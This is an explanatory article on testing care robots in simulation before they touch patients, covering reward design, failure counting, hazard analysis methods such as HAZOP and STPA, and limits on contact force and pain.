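# Testing care robots on simulated people to find their failures before they touch patients

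## Why care robots are tested on simulated people first

A care robot physically helps a person with daily activities such as eating, washing or dressing. A typical one is a jointed arm beside a bed or on a wheelchair, with a spoon or washcloth at its end. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023), a review of 87 papers, distinguishes these robots from socially assistive ones, which keep people company or prompt them to exercise.

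*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), an open-source simulator for this research, models six ordinary tasks that adults who need physical help commonly ask for. The table's last column gives the success rate of the best-scoring of four robots over 100 trials on a simulated person who held still.

| Task | What the robot has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Bring a loaded spoon to the mouth without spilling | 88% |
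| Drinking | Tilt a cup so that the water runs into the mouth | 72% |
| Scratching an itch | Rub a small tool on a given spot on the arm | 54% |
| Dressing | Pull the sleeve of a hospital gown up the arm | 26% |
| Bed bathing | Wipe a washcloth along the arm of someone lying down | 24% |
| Repositioning | Lift an arm that hangs off the bed back beside the body | 8% |

Research on care robots does not closely match the help people need. Nanavati and colleagues compared the share of people who need help with each activity to the share of 87 papers that addressed it. Feeding received plenty of attention, but dressing and bathing received little relative to the number of people who need help with them. None of the papers covered toileting or getting out of bed, both of which may require special hardware.

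Few robots that touch people have left the laboratory. Two care sites in Victoria, Canada, use five Obi feeding arms, according to Infobae's *Un asistente en la mesa* (2026). Residents press buttons to choose a dish and raise the spoon; they must be able to chew and swallow unaided, and staff watch them eat. According to The Straits Times' *‘You don’t feel so alone’*, an eldercare centre that opened in Beijing in March 2026 has three massage robots that are fully booked every day, but its supplier's most requested machine, a robot that works in close contact with its owner, is not yet in wide use. APPSO's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026) reports that nursing homes are piloting Chinese transfer and care machines, but gives no performance figures. The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (2026) describes feeding and bathing devices at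 a public showcase in Seoul. Many of the machines that care homes call robots never touch anyone: those in Global Times' *How large is China’s companion robot market?* play chess, deliver supplies and fold clothes, and the one in AP's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) reminds a man with dementia to eat and drink. Autonomous washing and lifting are still at the research stage. Lakshmipathy and Pollard (2026), in *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, judge that current systems are not safe or reliable enough for sustained contact, and they washed a manikin, a jointed dummy that stands in for a patient. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, had a humanoid robot carry a 15 kg manikin from a bed to a wheelchair without intervention, but they have not tried it with a person.

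### Touch as the purpose

Factories can make a robot largely safe by keeping it away from people, either with a fence or by stopping it when somebody comes near. This approach fails for a robot that washes, dresses or lifts people, because it has to touch them to do its job, and an arm that stops at every touch can't wash anyone. Collision detection is useful on the Obi feeding arm because its spoon should touch nothing on the way to the mouth.

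So safety depends on where the robot touches the person and how hard. Erickson and colleagues score both in their simulator, which penalises force on the body away from the place that needs help. Near that place, the penalty for high force starts only above 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-litre bottle of water. In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain that tests should measure more than whether the robot finished the task, because it can reach the correct part of the body and still press too hard or push a joint towards the end of its range.

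### A robot arm washing a forearm

In *Assistive Gym*, a simulated robot arm with seven joints washes the forearm of someone lying in bed. Ten times a second, the robot receives a set of readings: its own joint angles, the position and orientation of the washcloth tool, the force on that tool, and the positions of the person's shoulder, elbow and wrist. After each set, it makes a small change to each of its seven joint angles. The control policy, which is the function that turns the readings into the next movement, is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 nodes. It has no memory of earlier readings, so it cannot distinguish a force that has been climbing for a second from one that has just appeared.

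Nobody writes that function by hand. The designers write a reward instead, a number that the simulator computes at every step and that training tries to make as large as possible. Virtual markers sit 3 cm apart around the arm, and the reward rises when the tool comes closer to the arm and when it wipes a marker off. From this the simulator subtracts penalties for what the person would presumably dislike:

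reward = task progress − (w₁ × cost₁ + w₂ × cost₂ + …)

The penalties cover the speed of the tool, force in the wrong place, and force above 10 N in the right place. Each w is a weight that sets how much its penalty counts, and the designers choose these weights. If they set the weight on force too low, training will produce a robot that bruises patients while cleaning their skin.

A rollout is one run of the policy from a starting position to the end of the trial. For the forearm, it lasts 20 seconds, or 200 movements, and the simulator puts the person in a new resting pose before each rollout.

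All of this happens in a physics simulation, a program that represents the robot, the bed and the person as bodies with shape, mass and joints. Many times a second, it calculates which surfaces touch, what forces result and how everything moves next. Virtual reality lets a real person control the simulated one. In *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020), the person uses a headset and two hand controllers to move the simulated body's head, waist and arms. They can watch the robot approach and move an arm out of its way without a real robot touching them.

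The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and how it behaves with real bodies and objects. Ordinary details of the simulation can cause it. Miller and colleagues had fixed the simulated wheelchair to the floor, and their policies learned to lean on it, which would have tipped over a real one.

### Learning needs failures

The usual way to train such a policy is reinforcement learning. The policy starts with nearly random movements. After a batch of rollouts, the training program compares the rewards and adjusts the network so that movements which led to more reward become more likely, then runs another batch. Bad rollouts are unavoidable because the policy learns the penalty for pressing too hard from rollouts in which it pressed too hard.

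Training a policy also takes many attempts. Erickson and colleagues trained each one on 50,000 rollouts of 20 seconds, as did the later virtual reality study. With a real person, that would mean about 278 hours of a half-trained robot working at their arm or mouth for each policy. Erickson's team trained a policy for each pairing of six tasks and four robots, three times over from different random starts. The first set of results alone therefore took 72 training runs and 20,000 simulated hours, which is more than two years without a break. As the table shows, the best washing policy from those runs still failed in three quarters of baths.

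The cost of training in simulation is electricity. With 36 simulations running in parallel, most of the policies took 2 to 19 hours to train, but dressing took about six days because cloth is slow to simulate. More recently, Miller and colleagues ran 2,048 simulated transfers in parallel on one consumer graphics card and, in about an hour, trained competitive policies for lifting a person.

Their paper also describes such failures. For comparison, they trained a policy with a simpler reward, given for bringing the person closer to the wheelchair, whether or not the robot kept hold of them on the way. They repeated the training five times on the longer of two routes. In one run the robot carried the person upside down by the ankles, in two it threw the person into the air, and in a fourth the person turned a full somersault. The robot completed the transfer only in the fifth run. All of these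 policies scored well on the reward, so someone had to see the robot's behavior to know that the reward was wrong.

Some training methods lead to fewer serious failures. A robot can copy a human expert, and Lakshmipathy and Pollard recorded trained clinicians washing real people for this purpose. But demonstrations aren't always possible. When Miller and colleagues asked an expert to lift the manikin by remote control, it kept slipping faster than the expert could react. Engineers can also plan the contact forces from an explicit model of the robot and person, which provides useful safety guarantees as long as the model of the person is accurate. Because these alternatives exist, I would not base the case for simulation on training alone.

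 However a policy comes about, someone still has to find out how often it fails.

### Counting rare failures

A failure that happens once in a thousand washes will probably not show up in fifty. How many trials without a failure does it take to be reasonably sure that failures are rare?

Call the true chance of failure in one trial p, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of getting through a single trial cleanly is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely, so a long clean run is evidence against a large p. The usual convention rules out any p that would have produced the clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives satisfies

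(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Take natural logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. That leaves

p ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Thirty such trials only show that the rate is below 1 in 10. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in those 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

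Even 1 failure in 1,000 is not a strict standard for something that happens every day. If a robot washes a person's arm twice a day, it does 730 washes a year, and at that rate the chance of at least one failure in the year is about 52%. Similarly, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot making 10,000 movements a day, 99% of them as intended, makes 100 mistakes a day.

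If a real trial takes ten minutes, including the time to settle the volunteer and reset the robot, 3,000 trials take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. The result holds for only one version of the policy, so the trials have to be repeated after any retraining. At a physical test centre in Qingdao, 45 companies have 210 elderly-care products in training and testing, and human trainers guide robots through repetitions of grasping and balancing, according to Xinhua's *Elderly care robots trained, tested in E China's Shandong* (2026). At the training speeds of *Assistive Gym*, 3,000 simulated trials of most tasks take between seven minutes and a little over an hour, and researchers can run them again after every change.

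### What else a simulator offers

A simulator can repeat a trial exactly. If the robot presses too hard on the forearm in one rollout, a researcher can restore the same pose and starting position, change one thing, and see whether the force drops. Real equipment does not allow this, even without a patient. When Miller and colleagues replayed one recorded trajectory on their physical robot, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. For the 3/n rule above to apply, though, the simulated poses and bodies have to vary, because three thousand identical rollouts count as only one trial.

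The simulator also provides quantities that are hard to measure on a patient. A sensor in the robot's wrist gives the total force on the washcloth, but measuring how that force spreads over the skin would require a sensing layer between cloth and arm, which would change the wash. He and colleagues read the contact force and how far each of the person's joints is from its limit directly from the simulation. They withhold these values from the policy under test because a real robot would not have them.

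Simulation also allows tests that no ethics committee would approve. *Assistive Gym* can give its simulated person a tremor, weak joints or a reduced range of motion. To imitate spasms, Miller and colleagues hit the simulated person's chest at random moments during the lift with forces of 300 to 500 N, about the weight of 30 to 50 kg. Policies trained this way held the person closer and more firmly. It is less clear whether this is better for the person, because the reward had no term for how hard the arms squeeze.

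### The objection

A simulated person is built on guesses about real people, such as how heavy the arm is, how the skin gives way and what the person does when the cloth is cold. A policy can perform very well with that simulated person and badly with everyone else. The 3/n rule doesn't guard against this. If nobody in the simulated population ever jerks an arm away, 3,000 rollouts without a failure provide no evidence about how the policy will perform with people who do. Erickson and colleagues traced the poor performance of their first policies in virtual reality to differences between simulated and real bodies.

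Testing on manikins or healthy volunteers also involves guesses about patients. A manikin does not flinch, and a healthy volunteer is a poor model of a frail patient. Half of the papers that Nanavati and colleagues reviewed had no participants with disabilities, although the robots were meant for people with disabilities. The assumptions behind a simulated person are at least written down, so critics can find and change them. The evidence below on how accurate those assumptions are comes from tests with real people in virtual reality and from force sensors on manikins.

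## The kinds of failure that matter when a robot touches a person

The best washing policy in *Assistive Gym* failed in about three quarters of baths, but that figure doesn't show what happened to the person. In a failed bath, the robot may have stopped short of the elbow and left some skin dirty, or it may have pinned the forearm against the bed rail, and a success rate counts either one as a single failure.

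It makes more sense to sort failures by what happens to the person. A failure mode is a distinct way the robot harms the person or fails to help. The nine below cover most of what can go wrong in feeding, washing, dressing and lifting. The causes listed are examples, since each failure can have several.

| What happens to the person | Care example | A possible cause | Measurable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
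| Too much force | A washcloth presses hard on the forearm | The arm follows its path too stiffly | Peak force, the largest contact force in a trial |
| Contact in the wrong place | A spoon hits the cheek | The camera misplaces the mouth | Any force outside the target region |
| Clamping | The tool traps a forearm against the bed rail | The planned path ignores the rail | Force on opposite sides of the limb at once |
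| A joint bent past its limit | The robot lifts a stiff arm too high | Designers assumed a healthy range of motion | Degrees left before the joint's limit |
| A garment that snags and pulls | A cuff catches on the thumb | The camera cannot see the hand inside the sleeve | Force climbs while the sleeve stands still |
| No yielding or stopping | The person says "stop" and the wiping goes on | The command reaches the motors late | Seconds from the request until the force falls |
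| Misplaced food or liquid | Hot soup lands on the chest, or water fills the mouth too fast | The gripper weakens | Amount spilled, temperature, flow into the mouth |
| Sudden motion that startles | The arm jerks beside the face | The planner switches abruptly to a new path | Acceleration close to the body |
| Help that never arrives | The sleeve stays at the elbow | The robot waits for a posture that the person cannot hold | Share of the task left undone, waiting time |

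Peak force is the easiest of these signs to record, but it can miss an overloaded joint. A 10-newton push on the wrist of an outstretched arm, half a metre from the shoulder, puts a torque of 5 newton-metres on the shoulder, while the same push 10 cm from the shoulder produces only 1 newton-metre. A robot could therefore stay under a force limit everywhere on the arm and still push a stiff shoulder past its range.

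Clamping needs its own row for a similar reason. A person's free arm moves away when something pushes it, which keeps the force down, but an arm with a rail behind it can't. The force then rises for as long as the robot keeps moving, and the person may not be able to pull free. Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, point out that the severity of a contact depends on the amount of pressure, how concentrated it is and how long it lasts.

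When a garment snags, the robot may pull on the person's arm through the cloth without touching them. Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, deliberately caused snags while a robot arm pulled a sleeve onto two healthy participants. In three trials with the robot's force monitoring switched off, the force reached 40 to 60 newtons, and the participant ended each trial by pressing the emergency stop. With monitoring on, the robot paused at 35 newtons. In one snag logged in detail, the force took 7.6 seconds to climb from 15 to 35 newtons, which is plenty of warning even for a policy with no memory of earlier readings. Such a policy could, for instance, slow down whenever the latest reading is above 15 newtons.

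Delgado Bellamy's team warn that a sudden emergency stop, which safety rules for factory robots often recommend, can hurt someone who is halfway into a jacket or leaning on the robot for balance. If the arm freezes while the sleeve is taut, the sleeve keeps pulling on the shoulder. In the logged snag, the robot paused about 5 milliseconds after the force passed the limit, then took another 0.4 seconds to switch to a compliant mode in which the participant could move it by hand. The useful measurement is the time until the force on the person falls, which can be much longer than the time until the motors stop.

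A robot's sudden motion may do no direct harm, but a person who flinches can knock a hot cup or push an arm into the robot. The severity of a spill depends on the contents. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hot coffee and iced water, which a robot may be equally likely to spill. Choking is harder to test in simulation because it depends on how the person swallows.

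### Five routes to the same bruise

The table sorts failures by effect because effects determine how bad a failure is. Repairing one requires its cause. Suppose the robot pins a forearm against the bed rail. At least five kinds of fault could lead to that:

- **Perception.** A blanket covers the forearm, and the camera misplaces it by a few centimetres.
- **Planning.** The robot knows where the forearm and the rail are, but its path to the next patch of skin leaves no room between them.
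- **Control.** The path is fine, but the arm follows it so stiffly that it keeps pushing after contact.
- **Hardware.** A motor dies and the robot's arm sinks onto the forearm under its own weight.
- **A wrong assumption about the person.** The designers expected people to move an arm out of the way, and this patient can't.

The bruise may look the same in all five cases, but a better camera helps only with the first. A single fault can also cause different failures. A camera that lags by half a second can make the robot miss a patient's mouth at lunch and snag a cuff at bedtime.

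A simulator can separate causes by introducing one fault at a time. Nguyen and colleagues built FailBench, a simulation framework with a fault injector that changes the robot mid-movement. The injector can cut a motor's power, loosen a joint, add noise or a slow drift to a position sensor, or disable the gripper. Because it alters the simulated machine, the physics engine calculates how the arm falls and what it hits. Some faults start at once and others build up gradually. Researchers can choose when each begins, which is important because a dead shoulder motor matters far more when the arm is above someone's face than when it is parked beside the bed.

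Many dangerous situations arise while every part of the robot is working. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, analysed a two-armed robot that holds patients with weak upper bodies in position for a breast X-ray. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing or from people misreading what the robot was doing. Injecting hardware faults would not reveal, for example, that a radiographer might accept a posture before the patient has settled, or that a patient might move away before the arms have returned to rest.

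### HAZOP on one sleeve

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, done before any trial. It needs only people who know the robot and its users, and a description of the task.

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the process industries. Engineers take a quantity in a plant, such as the temperature in a tank, and combine it with each guide word on a fixed list. For example, they combine "temperature" with "more" and consider what happens if the tank overheats. Guiochet (2016) adapted the method to robots that touch people in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, applying the guide words to diagrams of what the robot and the person do at each step.

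In one dressing action, for example, the robot pulls a sleeve from the wrist to the elbow of someone sitting in a chair. The analyst writes down what should happen and what must be true beforehand: the hand is through the cuff, the arm is raised, and the gripper holds only the sleeve. Then the analyst applies each guide word to the action and its conditions and asks what the result would mean for the person.

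| Guide word | What goes differently | Effect on the person | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The pull never starts | Sits with one hand in a cuff | A lost confirmation message |
| More | The pull is harder than planned | Strained shoulder | A wrong force setting |
| Less | The pull is too weak | Sleeve bunches below the elbow | A slipping gripper |
| Part of | The cuff passes the fingers but not the thumb | Thumb bends back | The camera cannot see inside the cuff |
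| Other than | The robot pulls the shirt that the person already wears | Collar tightens at the neck | The camera confuses two fabrics |
| Early | The pull starts before the hand is through | Fingers fold inside the sleeve | A fixed timer |
| Late | The pull starts after the arm has dropped | Cloth catches at the elbow | The person tired while waiting |

The analyst also records a severity and a safeguard for each row. The safeguard for "early" might be that the robot doesn't pull until the camera has seen the fingertips beyond the cuff. Testers can check this in simulation by starting some rollouts with the fingers still inside and seeing whether the robot waits.

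The method produces long lists of deviations. Guiochet's main example is a robotic walker with moving handles that helps elderly patients stand up, sit down and walk. The standing-up task alone has nine conditions, and combining them with six guide words gives 54 deviations. For the whole walker, one analyst worked through 317 deviations in the conditions and 676 in the messages between patient and robot. Fewer than a third were meaningful. These yielded 16 hazards, including robot parts that catch the patient's clothes and a robot that keeps moving after it has detected a problem. The work took less than half a month.

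The list included every hazard that safety and robotics experts had found in an earlier workshop, and some they had missed, such as the walker getting in the way of medical staff in an emergency. This is good evidence that guide words improve on brainstorming, but it does not show that the list is complete. Guiochet states that no single technique finds all the hazards.

### STPA on the same sleeve

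Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands and treats an accident as a control problem, in which a person or machine gave an unsafe command or failed to give a necessary one. This can happen even when every component works as designed.

The analyst first names the harm to prevent, here an injured shoulder, and the hazard that leads to it, a robot that pulls on a caught sleeve. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what. The robot's controller sends commands such as "pull" and "pause" to the robot's arm and receives force readings and camera images. The diagram also includes the person, because they can ask the robot to stop and can move their own arm.

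The analyst then looks for situations in which each command would be unsafe. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) lists six types of unsafe control action. For the sleeve they give:

- **Provided:** the robot pulls although the cuff has caught on the thumb.
- **Not provided:** it does not pause while the force climbs.
- **Too early:** it pulls before the hand is through the cuff.
- **Too late:** it pauses only after the shoulder has taken the strain.
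- **Applied too long:** it keeps pulling once the sleeve has reached the shoulder.
- **Stopped too soon:** it stops with tight cloth around a bent elbow.

Last, the analyst asks how each unsafe action could happen. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) looks for flaws in five places: the controller's inputs, its algorithm, its model of the process it controls, its outputs and the feedback it receives. If the robot does not pause, someone may have entered the wrong force limit, or the algorithm may wait for too many high readings in a row. The controller's model may place the hand beyond the cuff when it is still inside. The pause command may arrive late, or the force sensor may read low. A simulator can reproduce all of these faults, and each leads to a different safeguard.

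HAZOP and STPA find some of the same failures with the sleeve, most obviously a pull that comes too early. STPA adds the stop that comes too soon, which is easy to overlook because stopping looks safe. It also lets the analyst treat the person's actions as part of the system. Stefanakos and colleagues applied it separately to radiographers and patients. The radiographers' errors tended to involve timing, attention or too much trust in the automation, while the patients' errors came more from movement, discomfort or difficulty communicating. A louder alarm might help a distracted radiographer, but it wouldn't help a patient who can't speak up.

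### What the dressing review found missing

Delgado Bellamy and colleagues tried both approaches on a two-armed Baxter robot that helps people into jackets, gowns and shoes. For the robot's errors they used SHARD, a variant of HAZOP with five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. They applied these to about 20 points in a flowchart of the task and recorded 105 hazards. They applied STPA to the user's actions and recorded another 41. They rated severity in words, from annoyance through discomfort and bruising to sprains and incapacity. One researcher did the analysis and another looked for anything it had missed.

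The reviewer found three gaps. The methods could fail to cover the timing of actions that the robot and the person perform together. Although the guide words include "early" and "late", the dressing scenario assumed that the user follows the planned sequence, and real people put an arm out before the robot is ready or change their minds halfway. The analysis also paid little attention to others in the room, such as relatives and pets, who could distract the user or get hurt. Finally, it barely covered effects that depend on the person's health and build up over months. A delay that is only annoying once may, if repeated, lead someone to give up on the robot, and too much help could make a person more dependent.

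For slow effects, the team suggest adding the guide word "periodically" and having a clinician judge the answers. This is sensible, though they did not test it. Observation may do more than another guide word to close the gap in timing, because even healthy people can react in ways that a flowchart leaves out. Rafiq and colleagues, who built on this review, had an occupational therapist pull a sleeve onto seven healthy volunteers who imitated the stiff postures of stroke patients. Over 28 trials, they measured the forces and introduced disturbances to see how the therapist adapted.

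These gaps carry over into simulation. If the hazard list doesn't include a relative reaching across the bed, the simulation probably won't either.

### Probability times severity

A list of 146 hazards is too long to test evenly, so engineers commonly rank hazards by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. Nguyen and colleagues put this product into a formula for planning a robot's movements. Their planner chooses the sequence of positions x₁ to x_T that minimises

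Σₜ [ V(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) + w × Σⱼ Σᵢ Pₜ(xₜ, eᵢ, rⱼ | F) × S(eᵢ, rⱼ) ]

V is the penalty for moving from one position to the next. Each rⱼ is something that could do damage, such as the robot's body, the object it carries or the contents of that object. Each eᵢ is a person or thing nearby. P is the probability that rⱼ harms eᵢ if a failure F happens at that moment, and S is the severity of that harm. The weight w sets how much the planner will lengthen a movement to reduce the damage. With a large w, a robot carrying hot water takes a path farther from the person.

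P takes the failure for granted. That suits a planner that has to prepare for a fault it cannot foresee, but a comparison of failure modes also needs to include how often each one occurs:

risk = failure rate × P(harm | failure) × severity

Here is an example with invented numbers. A washing robot misses a patch of skin in 200 of every 1,000 washes, and one miss in 20 causes sore skin (severity 1). It clamps the forearm against the rail in 2 of every 1,000 washes, and half of those clamps cause a serious injury (severity 100).

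| | Missed wipe | Clamped forearm |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 washes | 200 | 2 |
| Chance of harm after a failure | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Severity | 1 | 100 |
| Risk per 1,000 washes | 10 | 100 |

The clamp carries ten times the risk of the missed wipe, even though the missed wipe is a hundred times more frequent. Without the failure rate, the scores would be 0.05 for the missed wipe and 50 for the clamp, which exaggerates the difference to a factor of a thousand.

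The result depends heavily on the severities. With these rates, the clamp scores higher than the missed wipe only if its injury counts as more than ten times as bad as sore skin. For a demonstration with objects on a table, *Failing Gracefully* sets severities of 10 for precious objects and 2 for ordinary ones. With those values in the washing example, the missed wipe would score 20 and the clamp 10. Labels such as "low" and "high" don't solve the problem, because they rank harms without showing how much worse one is than another. Clinicians and people who receive care should therefore help set the numbers, and testers should check whether changing them changes the ranking.

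The probabilities are no easier to obtain, and Guiochet found that they were usually too complex or impossible to establish during hazard analysis. Nguyen's team estimate P from how much the robot part and the object below it overlap when seen from above. This makes some sense for a cup that might fall on a laptop, but it would not work for a washcloth, which overlaps the forearm throughout both good and bad washes. For care tasks, testers have to count harmful contacts over many simulated rollouts instead.

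Even for falling objects, the geometric estimate was unreliable. The team planned four paths for an arm carrying an object over a table and simulated each path 60 times, with a 25% chance of a drop in each run. On two paths, the average observed damage was close to the prediction (0.40 against a predicted 0.36, and 0.27 against 0.24). On the other two, it was far higher (3.33 against 0.35, and 5.6 against 0.43). The path with the best combined score for movement and predicted damage did the most damage. About 15 drops per path is a small sample, but errors this large could easily reverse a ranking.

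### When the robot fails to help

A robot that never touches anyone is useless to a person who can't eat or wash alone, and the lack of help may be dangerous. Yet that robot would score very well if contact were treated as the main danger, as it has been so far.

Hazard analyses tend to give little weight to a robot's failure to help. One row in Guiochet's study covers a walker that doesn't help a patient stand because it wrongly detects a low battery. The table lists the effect as a confused patient and the severity as "None". That rating is reasonable if a nurse is nearby, but a patient who is alone and needs the toilet may try to stand without help and fall.

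If a mammography robot won't start, the patient may go without screening, and a cancer could grow undetected. Staff can't hold her during the X-ray because of the radiation, and Stefanakos and colleagues expect a patient to use the robot only once every three years. They cite an estimate that tens of thousands of eligible women in the UK face substantial barriers to screening. Their severity scale puts delays under "annoyance", though they argue that small non-physical harms can add up and that the scale should cover more of them.

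Missed care also adds up in the washing example. A robot that misses random patches of skin will probably reach each of them the next day, but one that always misses the same fold on the same person is much more likely to cause soreness. If the chance of soreness rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the missed wipe scores 100, the same as the clamp.

So failing to help belongs in the ranking, with a severity that depends on the task and on who else is there. Cleaner skin still does not justify more clamping, because a carer can usually see a missed patch and wash it but cannot undo a broken wrist. This argument weakens as the time until the next visit grows, and it may not hold at all for a person who lives alone.

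### Where the testing should go

How much testing a failure needs depends on its risk and on how hard it is to see in ordinary trials. A missed wipe that happens in one wash out of five will show up within the first few dozen trials. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a clamp rate above two in 1,000 washes takes about 1,500 trials without a clamp. Missed wipes therefore need little separate testing because every trial measures them, but testers should record which patch of skin the robot missed.

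Clamping, joints bent past their limits and failures to yield deserve the largest share of testing. They can cause lasting injury, and a frail person may be unable to escape. They also suit simulation because a physics engine already computes the contacts, joint angles and response times that reveal them. Testers can start simulated trials with the forearm close to the rail or the shoulder near its limit, and have the simulated person move or ask to stop at awkward moments. Failure rates from these trials apply only to those starting positions, so estimating the overall risk also requires trials with ordinary ones.

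Snags come next, but cloth is slow to simulate, and tests with a real sleeve and a force sensor may give better evidence for the money. Choking ranks high on severity, but a simulator that doesn't model swallowing can check only the spoon's position and the amount of food or water, no matter how many meals it simulates.

Every test of a safety stop should also record what state it leaves the person in. In the trials where Rafiq's team asked participants to help free the sleeve, 25 of 31 severe snags ended well. In the other six, the participant asked the robot to abort, so half of the 12 dressings were left unfinished. In another three trials, participants reported pain and asked the robot to slow down. Two of those ended at the elbow because the participant wanted the robot to go slower than its minimum speed. Aborting was probably right in all of these cases, but it would leave a patient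 at home with one arm in a jacket.

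## How much force is too much

In a simulated wash, the cloth presses on a forearm with a peak force of 40 newtons. The tester has to choose a limit to decide whether that counts as a failure. A sensible limit depends on the contact area, the duration, the body part and the person being washed, which is the hardest factor to account for.

### Force and pressure

Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on. If a robot pushes with 20 newtons through a 25 cm² washcloth pad, the pressure is 20 / 25 = 0.8 N/cm². If it pushes equally hard through the 1 cm² edge of a utensil, the pressure is 20 N/cm², or 25 times as high.

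Both figures are averages. If the pad slides onto the wrist bone and half the force passes through 1 cm² there, the pressure on the bone is 10 N/cm², more than 12 times the average.

A tester needs separate limits for force and pressure. For the muscle of the forearm, volunteer experiments suggest about 100 N and 50 N/cm². The utensil edge reaches the pressure limit at a force of only 50 N, while the pad reaches the force limit first, at a pressure of only 4 N/cm². *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) recommends multiplying the pressure limit by the real contact area to get the permitted force. This works for small areas, but for the pad it would allow 1,250 N, which the skin might tolerate but the bones and joints underneath would not.

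### Experiments on pain

The most widely used limits come from ISO/TS 15066 (*Robots and robotic devices*, 2016), the International Organization for Standardization's specification for factory robots that share a workspace with people. It sets the limits at the onset of pain, when a volunteer first reports slight pain, because researchers can measure this without injuring anyone.

Zanella and colleagues trace the numbers to two sources. One is a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. The other is a set of older German recommendations that drew on earlier measurements. DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, describes most of the limits in the specification as provisional because no complete set of verified values existed when the committee published it.

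To replace them, the Fraunhofer IFF, a German institute for applied research, tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. To test slow pinching, researchers strapped the body part in place and turned a crank that pushed a rod into it at 1 mm per second. The volunteer pressed a switch at the first slight pain, and the rod sprang back. To test impacts, they swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kg at the same spot, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". The rod and the pendulum ended in either a 14 mm square of aluminium with rounded edges or a foam-faced disc 3 cm across. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they wouldn't tense up beforehand. The team's physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle as too dangerous, so the limits there are estimates.

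The table compares the resulting force limits for the soft disc, in newtons, with the ISO values reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023).

| Place | ISO limit, sustained contact | Measured, slow pinch | Measured, impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face (jaw muscle) | 65 | 40 | 70 |
| Shoulder | 210 | 60 | 100 |
| Chest (breastbone) | 140 | 80 | 110 |
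| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 90 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 150 | 250 |
| Shin | 130 | 150 | 260 |

The ISO limits roughly agree with the Fraunhofer team's values on the hand and shin. On the trunk, the ISO limits are far higher, 3.5 times as high at the shoulder. Some of the gap may come from where the team pressed, because they tested exact points and pain thresholds can vary within a few centimetres. But a simulated robot that leans on the abdomen with 100 N would pass the ISO limit, even though that force would hurt most of the volunteers.

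Even the measured limits permit a good deal of pain. Each is the 75th percentile of the volunteers' thresholds, adjusted to a workforce that is 70% male. At the limit, three quarters of such a group already feel pain. The researchers fitted a curve to the thresholds at each place, and for a slow pinch on the forearm muscle it works out as

share of people in pain = 1 / (1 + (75 / F)^3.85)

where F is the force in newtons. Half of the group feel pain at 75 N and three quarters at 100 N, which is the proposed limit. At 50 N the share is about 17%, and at 35 N about 5%.

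The limit also depends on the mix of men and women. Men's thresholds at the breastbone were nearly twice as high as women's. Most care-home residents are women, and for a group of women the 80 N limit would fall to about 50 N.

Pressure limits are less certain than force limits. When the Fraunhofer team repeated the Mainz method on 11 people, they found much lower values. The 90th percentile for the abdomen was 335 N/cm² in the Mainz data and 49 N/cm² in theirs. Part of the gap may come from how each team filled in blind spots at the edges of the pressure sensor, but a tester who relies on the Mainz figure could allow nearly seven times too much pressure.

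### Pain and injury

None of the Fraunhofer tests injured anyone, even slightly. A few small studies suggest that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force that first causes pain. In a healthy adult, pain therefore gives an early warning, and a force limit set where pain begins leaves a margin before injury.

That margin between pain and injury is the main argument for basing factory force limits on pain. Some engineers consider the limits too strict for industry because they make robots slow. In care, the concern is that they may be too lenient, because the margin is based on people with healthy skin and bones.

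### The 2025 standard

In February 2025, ISO added the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 to its main standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2. According to Zanella and colleagues, the contact limits did not change, including the high values for the trunk. The limits are now in Annex M, which ISO's *Robotics* labels "informative", meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

The standard also excludes almost everything a care robot does. It doesn't cover healthcare, aids for physically impaired people, lifting or transporting people, or any place open to the public or to adults who are not at work. The 2016 specification also excluded non-industrial robots, though it noted that its safety principles could be useful elsewhere. Staying under these limits therefore doesn't mean a care robot complies with a standard for care, and its approval depends on other rules.

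The limits may soon change. *Collaborative Safety*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists June 2025 as the start of work on a new ISO document devoted to biomechanical thresholds.

### From force to speed

A limit on force also limits how fast the robot may be moving when it hits someone. In the usual model, the robot and the body part are two masses, and the soft tissue is a spring between them.

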